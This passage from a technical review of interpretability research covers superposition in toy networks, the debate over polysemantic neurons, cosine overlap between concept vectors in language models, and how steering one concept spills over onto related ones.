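Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

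where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, which grows when features overlap. Without the ReLU, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions.

The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, with directions 1 and −1. When only the first feature is present, h is 1, the second feature's score is −1, and the ReLU turns that score into zero. The network therefore recovers each feature correctly when it appears alone. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature independently appears in one text out of 100, they appear together in only one text out of 10,000, so the arrangement is worthwhile.

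Networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions behaved as this reasoning suggests. When all features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Adjacent directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so each feature produces a small false signal in its neighbours. The network learned negative biases that cut off these signals.

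Overlap of this kind cannot explain why subtracting royalty would remove a person. The features in these experiments are independent, so no two are more closely related than any other two. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. With superposition of independent features, subtracting a concept should therefore slightly disturb many unrelated concepts, without especially damaging related ones.

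Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always appear together, such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. When the network had enough dimensions, it made the directions of these features perpendicular. With only ten dimensions for two groups of ten features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between features from different groups. If large language models worked this way, concepts that often occur together would be the safest to separate by subtraction.

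The pattern reversed when Elhage and colleagues gave a network three pairs of such features but only two dimensions. The network placed the members of each pair side by side and, if the features were also common, collapsed each pair into a single direction. For two features a and b, it then stored only (a + b)/√2, which measures how much of both is present, and discarded the difference between them, so no subtraction can remove one and keep the other. No pair collapsed when each was present in less than about 5 per cent of the examples, but all three collapsed when each was present in 25 to 50 per cent.

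### When features occur together

Groups of features that always appear together are a crude model of language, because real words are only partly correlated. "Surgeon" and "hospital" often occur in the same text, but each also occurs without the other, and both are weakly associated with thousands of other words. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of network on the words of real texts and found that interference between features can help the network as well as harm it.

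In a network of this kind, the reconstruction of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal from the feature itself and the sum is the interference from the others. Elhage and colleagues mostly treated this sum as noise. But if feature j usually appears when feature i does, its contribution is evidence for feature i.

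A network with only one dimension can represent two words that always appear together. If both words have the direction 1/√2 and the bias is zero, each word receives 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, so the network reconstructs both at exactly 1. If one word did appear alone, the network would reconstruct both at 0.5, which is too low for the word that is present and too high for the one that is absent. A negative bias large enough to reduce the absent word to zero would also reduce the present word to zero.

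Prieto and colleagues show that this works in general for networks without the ReLU. A network with m dimensions can perfectly reconstruct data that vary in at most m independent directions. The interference on feature i then equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ, the part of xᵢ missing from the feature's own signal, |wᵢ|²xᵢ. Real text does not meet this condition exactly, but a modest number of directions, roughly corresponding to topics, account for much of the variation in which words appear. The remaining error produces some false signals, which a ReLU with a negative bias can suppress.

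Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. To keep features apart and filter out the interference, the network needs a direction of about length 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the shared solution, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favours sharing.

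Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features correlated like the months of a year, so that each was most likely to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a network without the ReLU would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in the pairs of opposites that Elhage and colleagues had found. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

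The main experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". They divided the articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the words appeared in each block as a list of ones and zeros. This gave about 1.6 million lists for training. The network had to compress each list into m numbers and then rebuild it. Because the inputs were words, the researchers knew the true features, which nobody knows for a large language model.

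With m = 200, the network has one dimension for every 50 words. It can reduce its error most by using those dimensions for the main ways words vary together and reconstructing each word from them. Words that appear in the same kinds of articles then get similar directions. A two-dimensional map of the word directions showed separate clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened as m rose to 800, since the network could then represent more of what distinguishes each word. They reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The evidence for clustering is mainly visual, and such maps can distort distances, but the clusters changed with m and weight decay as the theory predicts.

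Individual words show how the sharing works. "Beatles" is too rare in the collection to have a direction nearly to itself. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real articles, the network accounted for more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" appeared, and the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation samples containing it. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1, and "December" and "day" supplied part of the rest. "December" increases the output for "Christmas" when both are present, but when all 12 months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so the network does not wrongly indicate that "Christmas" is there.

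Prieto and colleagues did not subtract any of these vectors, but their formula gives the effect of doing so. Subtracting the direction wⱼ from the compressed activation lowers the score for word i, before the ReLU, by wᵢ·wⱼ. Subtracting "December" would therefore weaken "Christmas" by the amount that "December" had contributed. A word such as "Beatles", which gets most of its score from related words, could vanish if a researcher subtracted the vectors for several of those words, even without subtracting the vector for "Beatles" itself.

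Some words clustered with related words even though the network reconstructed them poorly, in some cases accounting for less than 30 per cent of their variation. The network had kept each word's general topic but lost most of its specific meaning. A vector for a poorly represented concept may therefore consist mostly of its topic. If so, subtracting the vector would remove that topic from everything else that depends on it.

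In one network with m = 800, Prieto and colleagues found that a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. The directions for the months became perpendicular at a smaller m than those for the Roman numerals, which kept their ordered arrangement up to a larger m. How much two related concepts overlap therefore depends on how common they are, how closely they are correlated, and the size of the network.

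This differs from the earlier toy models because the data are different. In the correlated pairs that Elhage and colleagues used, both the sum and the difference of the two features varied substantially, so keeping only the sum made the features indistinguishable. In real text, each word is correlated with many others to different degrees, so a few hundred shared directions can place related words near each other and still keep them partly distinct.

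### How far the toy models reach

These experiments show that having to compress real text with too little capacity, or with a penalty on large weights, is enough to make a network give related words overlapping directions. They do not establish that this is why concepts overlap in large language models.

Small changes to a toy model can alter its results. The post *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes what happens when the same kind of network is trained on an error that counts only the features that are present.

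With that change, dozens of features fit into two dimensions without a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues considered it "very unclear" what to generalize from their networks to real ones.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network that current language models use, with activations of 768 numbers. Its word directions again formed clusters, with the months in a circle. However, its task was to list the words that had appeared so far in the text, which is close to the original task of rebuilding a list of words. The experiment shows that the effect also occurs in a more realistic network, but not that predicting the next word produces it.

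Related concepts can also share directions without being correlated in the training data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned directions for the two map coordinates, and cities close together on the map had similar values along them. The full network was 98 per cent accurate. Keeping only those directions lowered accuracy to 93 per cent, and removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. The cities share directions here because the task requires comparing their coordinates. Overlap between related concepts in a large model is therefore not enough to show whether co-occurrence or the model's computations caused it.

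A more direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on texts that differ only in how often two concepts, such as fear and hospitals, occur together. If co-occurrence causes the overlap, the two concepts' directions should have a higher cosine similarity in the copy trained on texts where they occur together more often. Repeating this with larger models and different amounts of weight decay would test the other two predictions.

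### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the idea that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things. The challenge matters here because readers can easily mistake evidence about neurons for evidence about concept vectors.

Superposition and polysemanticity are not equivalent. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. In the simplest, a two-neuron network stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions, so there is no superposition, but each neuron still responds to both features.

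Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first served as an example of superposition, in which an image classifier called InceptionV1 seemed to spread its representation of cars over neurons for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks this interpretation was wrong, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He also retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version.

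According to Cammarata, neurons in a smaller network cover broader concepts rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, where a larger network has a separate neuron for each. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions. He cautions that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response one includes.

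Similar evidence comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect, although some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

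The dispute is unresolved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. These results complicate the claim that large models are easy to read, but the study did not test what individual neurons represent. A study of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate is still to come.

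The results of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap, even if correct, do not rule out overlap between related concepts. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 per cent counts only neurons that contribute unrelated concepts, so it would exclude a neuron that contributes both "surgeon" and "hospital". Concept vectors also describe the residual stream, to which many neurons contribute at once. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Suppose one neuron responds only to surgeons and adds (0.8, 0.6), while another responds only to hospitals and adds (1, 0). Each neuron has a single meaning, yet their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and projecting out the hospital vector would leave only 36 per cent of the surgeon score.

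Such overlap is hard to avoid because a layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In the small transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained, the ratio is four to one, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons.

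Cammarata's account of small networks supports the idea that related concepts share directions. A neuron that covers every kind of car resembles the collapsed feature pairs that Elhage and colleagues described, which kept what two features had in common and lost the difference between them. If a network represents taxis mainly through such a neuron, subtracting the neuron's vector to remove sports cars from a text would also remove the taxis.

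## Overlap measured between concept vectors in language models

The toy models predict that related concepts will share directions in a language model. Several studies from 2026 tested this by computing many concept vectors in real models and comparing them, without changing any activations. Related concepts overlapped, in some cases so closely that projecting out one vector would remove almost 90 per cent of the score for the other. But the measured overlap also depends on the contrast set and on the words in the texts, so a high cosine similarity does not always reflect how the model represents the concepts.

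Measurements in language models give reasons to doubt that a cosine near 1 between two concept vectors means the concepts are entangled, or that a cosine near 0 is a sign that they are independent. Researchers often interpret the cosine this way, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), a study of image models, does.

### Close neighbours among 1,036 concepts

The largest collection of vectors comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who used matched stories for each concept and its opposite. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, and they averaged each story's activations, skipping the first 50 tokens. Because matched stories share their characters and setup, topic and language should largely cancel. This makes a vector less likely to include an incidental subject, as the fear vector did with hospitals.

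In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth as opposed to coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy as opposed to indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability, and 0.850 with care. Its median similarity to all 1,035 other concepts is 0.163. The values fall gradually from the most similar concept to the least, so no natural boundary separates the concepts related to warmth from the rest.

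By the 1 − c² rule, projecting out warmth would leave 11 per cent of the score for empathy, 21 per cent for emotional availability and 28 per cent for care. A concept with median overlap would keep 97 per cent. Subtraction would therefore mostly damage a few concepts closely related to the target.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the stories. It is hard to write a warm character who isn't also empathetic, and a shared setup doesn't prevent this. The two vectors would then be similar even if the model had separate directions for warmth and empathy.

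Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the warmth and empathy vectors, which have a cosine of 0.943, could be a single direction measured twice, with some noise from the choice of stories. They split the stories for each concept into two halves and computed a vector from each. At the layer where warmth and empathy are about 19 degrees apart, two half-sample vectors for the same concept typically differ by only about 6 degrees. The researchers corrected for the extra noise in half-sized samples and compared each concept with its nearest neighbour across different halves, so that noise common to one half could not make the two look more alike. In all three models tested, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

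Warmth and empathy are therefore distinct directions. But if a researcher removed the empathy component from the warmth vector, each unit of the remaining vector would lower the warmth score by only 0.11, and matching the original effect would take about nine times as many units.

Scherbakov and colleagues also let an algorithm group the vectors by similarity, without telling it how they had classified the concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for 29 concepts related to cooperation and compromise had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with each other, and those for 63 concepts related to creativity averaged 0.38. Random groups of the same sizes averaged about 0.07. Some groups mixed concepts from different subjects. One contained correct code and valid syntax as well as conscientiousness and reliability.

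Much of the overlap comes from a few general contrasts. Four directions account for half of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, and 46 account for 90 per cent. The strongest accounts for almost a quarter of the total and runs from trust and collaboration to exploitation and sabotage. The researchers interpret it as a contrast between positive and negative. As a check, they computed a separate sentiment vector by subtracting one-star product reviews from five-star ones. The average of all the concept vectors is closely aligned with the strongest direction, and its cosine with the sentiment vector was about 0.3. This is far above chance, but sentiment leaves most of the direction unexplained.

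The median concept vector has about two thirds of its squared length in the six strongest directions. Subtracting a typical vector therefore mostly changes general qualities such as positivity or orderliness, and only partly changes the named concept. This may be less true of other collections. The concepts here were chosen for their relevance to AI safety, and many have a good and a bad side, whereas animals or cities would probably differ in other ways.

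The pattern of neighbours was almost the same in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. For the median concept, the ranking of all other concepts by cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.987 between models. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model's training, but it could still come from the texts, since all three sets of vectors came from the same stories.

### How the baseline changes the measured overlap

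Gangloff measured the effect of the contrast set. He took 136 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space", and had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each. He recorded the activation at the last token of each text and built each concept's vector in five ways. In the simplest, he subtracted the average activation over texts on history, biology, cooking, law and music. In the second, he subtracted the average over general mathematical texts. For the third and fourth, he started from the second and removed further directions. In the fifth, called centring, he subtracted the average over the texts for all the concepts.

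The table gives his results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The last two columns show how texts about a narrow concept, such as "square", score on the vector for a broader concept that directly includes it, such as "rectangle", and on the vector for an unrelated concept. A score of 1 means the texts score as high on a vector as texts about that vector's own concept.

| How the vectors were built | Mean cosine between concepts | Score on the broader concept | Score on an unrelated concept |
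|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Subtract general mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Same, then project out the general mathematics direction | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Same as the second, then remove the ten main directions of variation | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Subtract the average over all concepts (centring) | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

A text about rings differs from a recipe both in being about rings and in being mathematics, so a vector made by subtracting non-mathematical texts contains both differences. Gangloff measured the second difference separately, as the average over general mathematical texts minus the average over non-mathematical texts. The vectors built against the non-mathematical texts had an average cosine of 0.71 to 0.74 with this general mathematics direction, so about half of their squared length lay along it.

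To estimate how much overlap this can create, suppose each vector is u + m, where u is specific to the concept and m is the general mathematics direction. Suppose also that the specific parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to m, and that m has length 1.5. (Gangloff found that m was 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the typical specific part.) The dot product of two such vectors is 1.5² = 2.25, and the squared length of each is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. Their cosine similarity is therefore 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, even though the two concepts share only the fact that they are mathematical.

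Centring removes m because m is part of every vector and therefore part of the average that is subtracted. Gangloff used the same concept texts, model, layer and token position each time, so the fall in average cosine from 0.80 to 0 must be due to the change in contrast set.

A contrast set of recipes and legal texts leaves mathematics in the vector for "ring", just as the mixed texts in the queen example left a person component in the royalty vector, but on a larger scale. At a cosine of 0.80, projecting out the "ring" vector would leave only 36 per cent of the score for another mathematical concept, even one unrelated to rings. A researcher who wanted to remove rings from a text about graphs could therefore remove much of its mathematics.

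Centred vectors add up to about zero, as with the eight emotions discussed earlier, so their positive and negative cosines must roughly cancel. The average cosine can therefore be zero even when some concepts overlap. The last two columns of the table show this overlap. After centring, texts about a narrow concept still scored 0.76 on the broader concept but about zero on unrelated ones. Similarly, *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) computes vectors for 171 emotions, subtracts their overall average and still finds a cosine of 0.97 between "happy" and "joyful" and 0.94 between "afraid" and "scared".

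Centring also measures each concept against a baseline, the average of the listed concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues object that if most emotions on the list are negative, a centred vector for calm will mainly measure positive against negative feeling, and will change when the list does. They avoid this by naming an opposite for each concept, but the vector then depends on which opposite they choose. The cosine between two concept vectors therefore depends on the list or the chosen opposites as well as on the two concepts.

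Gangloff also tested whether word counts alone could explain the remaining overlap. He built a second set of vectors from weighted counts of the words and word pairs in the same texts. With the vectors from the 7-billion-parameter model, a text's score on a broader concept fell from 0.42 when that concept was three steps from the text's own concept in a chart of mathematical definitions to 0.26 when it was five steps away. The word-count vectors gave the same decline. When he removed the part of the model's scores that word counts could predict, the decline disappeared. The similarity between related mathematical concepts may therefore reflect little more than the vocabulary their texts share.

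His vectors also did not show which of two concepts includes the other. If they did, texts about squares should score higher on "rectangle" than texts about rectangles do on "square", but this held for only 54 to 59 per cent of pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. Inclusion matters for the subject of a sentence because every queen is a person but most people are not queens. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this difference.

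### How a low average hides close neighbours

The vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* represent 500 words in Gemma3-27B, each measured against the average of 100 unrelated nouns. The average cosine between two of these vectors was only 0.032. Taken alone, this figure might suggest that the concepts barely overlap, which would contradict the findings above.

The standard deviation of the cosines, however, was 0.281. Random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space also have an average cosine of about zero, but their standard deviation is only about 0.014. The cosines between the concept vectors were therefore about 20 times as spread out as those between random directions. Their average is low because positive and negative values cancel.

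The damage from a projection depends on the square of the cosine, so positive and negative cosines do not cancel. With this mean and standard deviation, the average squared cosine is 0.281² + 0.032², or about 0.08. Projecting out one of the 500 vectors would therefore remove about 8 per cent of the score for another chosen at random, compared with about 0.02 per cent for random directions. If the cosines followed a bell curve, each word would have about 11 neighbours with a cosine above 0.6, and each neighbour would lose more than a third of its score if that word's vector were projected out. The actual number of close neighbours may be higher or lower.

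Some of this overlap does not come from related meanings. A single direction accounts for 18.4 per cent of the variation among the 500 vectors. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects score high on it, while prompts about abstract concepts or the model's own identity score low. Words such as "garlic" and "scorpions" could therefore have similar vectors because both name concrete things.

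The same caution applies to methods that represent a concept by several directions. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compares the 20 leading directions for sentiment, depression and political leaning in five models. It measures overlap as the average share of squared length that one concept's directions lose when a researcher removes the other's. Overlap was 22 to 33 per cent between sentiment and depression, but 4 to 18 per cent between either of them and political leaning. Sentiment and depression had the highest overlap of the three pairs at all 168 combinations of model and layer. Averaging the three pairs would have understated the risk that removing sentiment poses to the representation of depression.

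### Word form as a source of overlap

Two activations can also be similar because they come from the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how much a shared word contributes compared with a shared meaning. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then formed four kinds of sentence pair:

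- the same word with the same meaning
- the same word with different meanings, such as the two kinds of bank
- different words with the same meaning
- different words with different meanings

They recorded how strongly the neurons inside each layer responded at the word and compared the two lists by cosine similarity. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word used with two meanings produced more similar responses than two synonyms did. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

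To compare layers, they divided the difference between these two averages by the full range, from the same word with the same meaning down to unrelated words. This ratio is positive when a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which fits the earlier "bank" example, where context gradually separates the meanings. But the ratio stayed above zero at every layer of every model, so the word itself still had some effect.

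Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for the directions responsible. For each of 62 words, they averaged the neuron responses to the word and subtracted the average for its synonyms. This should cancel the shared meaning and leave mainly the word's form. They found the main directions of variation among these 62 differences and projected those directions out.

Removing 20 directions, less than 1 per cent of the dimensions, reduced the ratio by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in Pythia-1B. The gap between the two averages shrank more, by about three fifths in GPT-2 and two thirds in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap, making synonyms more similar than the two meanings of one word. Much of the effect of word form therefore lies in a small part of the space.

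These measurements are of neurons inside the layers, while most concept vectors describe the residual stream. But the neurons add to that stream, so word form could still distort the cosines between concept vectors. Vectors for two meanings of "bank" would look too similar because they share a word, and vectors for "doctor" and "physician" would look too different because the words differ. The 500 vectors from Gemma3-27B could make related concepts look too different in this way, since each vector comes from one short prompt that names the concept.

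This problem should affect vectors from whole stories less. For the median pair in the collection by Scherbakov and colleagues, none of the stories names the concept it illustrates. The researchers also replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with their originals, though one, for a tendency towards utilitarian arguments, fell to 0.78. A few telltale words therefore do not account for most of these vectors. This is consistent with Gangloff's result, because his word counts used the whole vocabulary of the texts.

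If two meanings of a word share neurons, changing one meaning might damage the other. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 by disabling selected neurons, replacing each one's response with its average. They first chose neurons that responded very differently to the two meanings, less than 1 per cent of the total. Disabling 142 neurons tuned to one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Disabling the neurons tuned to the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on that meaning and 0.10 on the first. Disabling 142 neurons that responded alike to both meanings changed perplexity by −0.07 and 0.17, so it did not single out a meaning but did little harm to either.

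They also used ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to alter what it predicts about a subject. They edited the prediction for one meaning of a word and measured how well the other meaning survived. The standard method scored 0.519 for selectivity. Restricting the edit to neurons that distinguish the meanings raised the score to 0.540, and restricting it to neurons that don't distinguish them lowered the score to 0.512. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Shared word form seems to explain some of the damage that an edit to one meaning does to the other, but probably not most of it.

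### Whether the model uses the overlap

As the arithmetic showed, the harm from removing a shared direction depends on how later layers use it, which cosine similarity does not measure. If those layers respond strongly to the direction, even a small overlap can matter.

Gangloff compared emotions with mathematical concepts. For each concept, he estimated the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name and measured its cosine with the concept vector. The cosine averaged only 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in another for emotions, and was 0.01 to 0.02 for most mathematical concepts. He then added each concept vector to the activations and ranked every token by how much its probability had increased. The emotion's name typically ranked between 20th and 60th, while the names of most mathematical concepts ranked between about 1,500th and 29,000th. A cosine below 0.1 was therefore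 enough to clearly affect the output, so a value near zero does not establish that two directions are independent in practice.

The effect of a direction also varies from one sentence to another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimates, for individual activations, the direction that would most promote words related to a concept. In most of the models tested, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept only 10 to 40 per cent of its alignment in another. Concept vectors average over many contexts, so the cosine between two of them may poorly predict how subtracting one affects a particular sentence.

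*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also argues that two other measures give only correlational evidence that a model's concepts can be changed independently. The researchers therefore test causation by steering one concept and measuring the change in others. Steering changed the intended concepts, but it also significantly changed concepts that should have stayed the same.

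## Steering experiments: what else changes when one concept is moved

If a model uses the overlap between two concepts, steering along one concept's vector should also change the other, and the change should grow with their cosine similarity. Two studies of everyday adjectives found this pattern, one in the model's input and the other in its middle layers. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly a researcher steers, and some vectors fail to change even the concept they target. Researchers have also exchanged one concept for another with little effect on anything else, so some of the damage from plain subtraction may be avoidable.

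### Spillover in token embeddings

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard or kind to cruel. The ratings are correlated. For example, words rated as soft also tend to be rated as kind. Three underlying scales (roughly good to bad, strong to weak, and active to passive) account for much of the variation across dozens of others.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. They compared the embeddings of 301 words with survey ratings of those words on 28 scales. The survey had 1,750 respondents, approximately representative of the US population, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. To compute a concept vector for each scale, also called a semantic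 axis, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful", and averaged the differences between the embeddings in each pair.

The axes matched human judgement fairly well. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the cosine similarity between a word and an axis correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two axes also correlated at 0.76 with how closely the two scales were related in the survey. Many pairs of axes were almost perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

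The researchers then shifted the embeddings of individual words. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" by 0.35 times its own length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The shift made the model more likely to answer "kind". They repeated this for every word and pair of axes, using all ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the two options.

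Spillover rose with cosine similarity in all three Gemma models. It was greatest in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, where spillover between the most closely aligned pairs averaged about 10 percentage points. At a cosine of 0.3, shifting a word by 0.35 along one axis moves it by only about 0.1 along the other. The relationship was similar but moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

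### Spillover in the middle layers

Researchers usually steer in later layers, where activations also reflect context. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) therefore repeated the test in a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, with all 360 words from the survey and 32 scales. They computed each word's vector by averaging the model's activations over four short prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word. They again built each axis from ten pairs of opposites.

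The match with the survey was closer than in the embeddings. Correlations between people's ratings and the words' positions on the axes ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. The cosines between axes again followed the correlations between the scales in the survey.

If the 32 axes were perpendicular, any three directions could account for at most about 9 per cent (3/32) of their variance. The three main directions accounted for over 45 per cent in the 3B model and over 33 per cent in the 70B model. Together they cover nearly the same space as the three main components of the human ratings, and the leading direction in each set runs from good to bad. This resembles the contrast between positive and negative that dominated the 1,036 concept vectors described earlier.

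To test whether the model uses these overlaps, the researchers added an axis f to the activation w of the word being rated:

w′ = w + 0.33 |w| f/|f|

The added vector is always a third as long as the activation. This strength was chosen because it affected the answers without making them incoherent.

For the word "piano", the researchers ask the model whether it associates the word more with "soft" or "hard", and begin its reply with "I find piano to be more". They add the beautiful-to-ugly axis only to the tokens for "piano", which appears once in the question and once in the reply. They then compare the probabilities of "soft" and "hard" as the next word. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" makes "soft" more likely.

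The experiment leaves the final token, "more", unsteered. Steering there might have raised the score of "soft" directly, without changing how the model represents the piano. Instead, the change has to travel from "piano" to the end of the prompt through the later layers. The spillover is therefore evidence that the model represents the piano itself as softer.

Across all pairs of axes, cosine similarity strongly predicted the direction and size of the spillover. The researchers ran every test twice, once adding the axis and once subtracting it, then reversed the sign of the subtraction result and averaged the two. The pattern therefore applies to subtraction too, although the averaging hides any difference between the two operations.

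The results do not show where the overlap comes from. "Beautiful" and "ugly" express approval or disapproval as well as describing looks, and so do most of their synonyms. An axis built from ten such pairs would partly reflect good versus bad, even if the model had a separate direction for beauty. So the choice of contrast words could have caused part of the spillover, as the mixed texts did in the queen example.

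*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) supports the view that overlap drives spillover. It tabulates the dot products between vectors for different human values and uses them to predict how steering towards one value affects the others. Correcting for the overlaps improved the steering, but the paper calls overlap only "a primary source" of the interference, so the interference may also have other sources.

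### Why weaker spillover need not mean cleaner concepts

Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the target scale itself. The smaller spillover does not by itself show that the larger model keeps its concepts further apart. If steering moves the target by 20 points and a neighbour by 10 in one model, and by 2 and 1 in another, the concepts are equally entangled in both. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference mainly to the larger model's greater resistance to steering.

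The low figures could mislead a researcher who subtracts a concept from a large model. The researcher might see little spillover at the usual strength and increase the strength until the target changes enough, but the spillover would then grow too. Comparing models fairly requires measuring spillover at strengths that have the same effect on the target.

Measured spillover also depends on the scale used. In Qwen3 1.7B, many pairs of axes appeared to have almost no spillover when it was measured as a change in probability. The model had often started with a probability near 0 or 1 for one of the two answers, where even a doubling, such as from 1 to 2 per cent, can look tiny. The cluster of near-zero effects disappeared when the researchers measured the change in log-odds, which does not compress changes near 0 or 1.

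*PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, compares spillover with the effect on the target trait. Its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601. Steering with only the "nervous" vector made the model more careless as well as more nervous, but the increase in carelessness was only 18 per cent of the increase in nervousness. If both traits responded equally to movement along their own vectors, the overlap would predict about 60 per cent. The two traits may respond differently, or later layers may partly separate them. Overlap can therefore predict which traits will change without predicting how much they will change.

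### When a vector misses its own target

Spillover is easiest to interpret when a vector reliably changes its target, but many difference-of-means vectors don't. Braun studied why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering Llama 2-7B-Chat worked on some of these sets and failed on others, and that even vectors that worked on average could push individual answers in the wrong direction.

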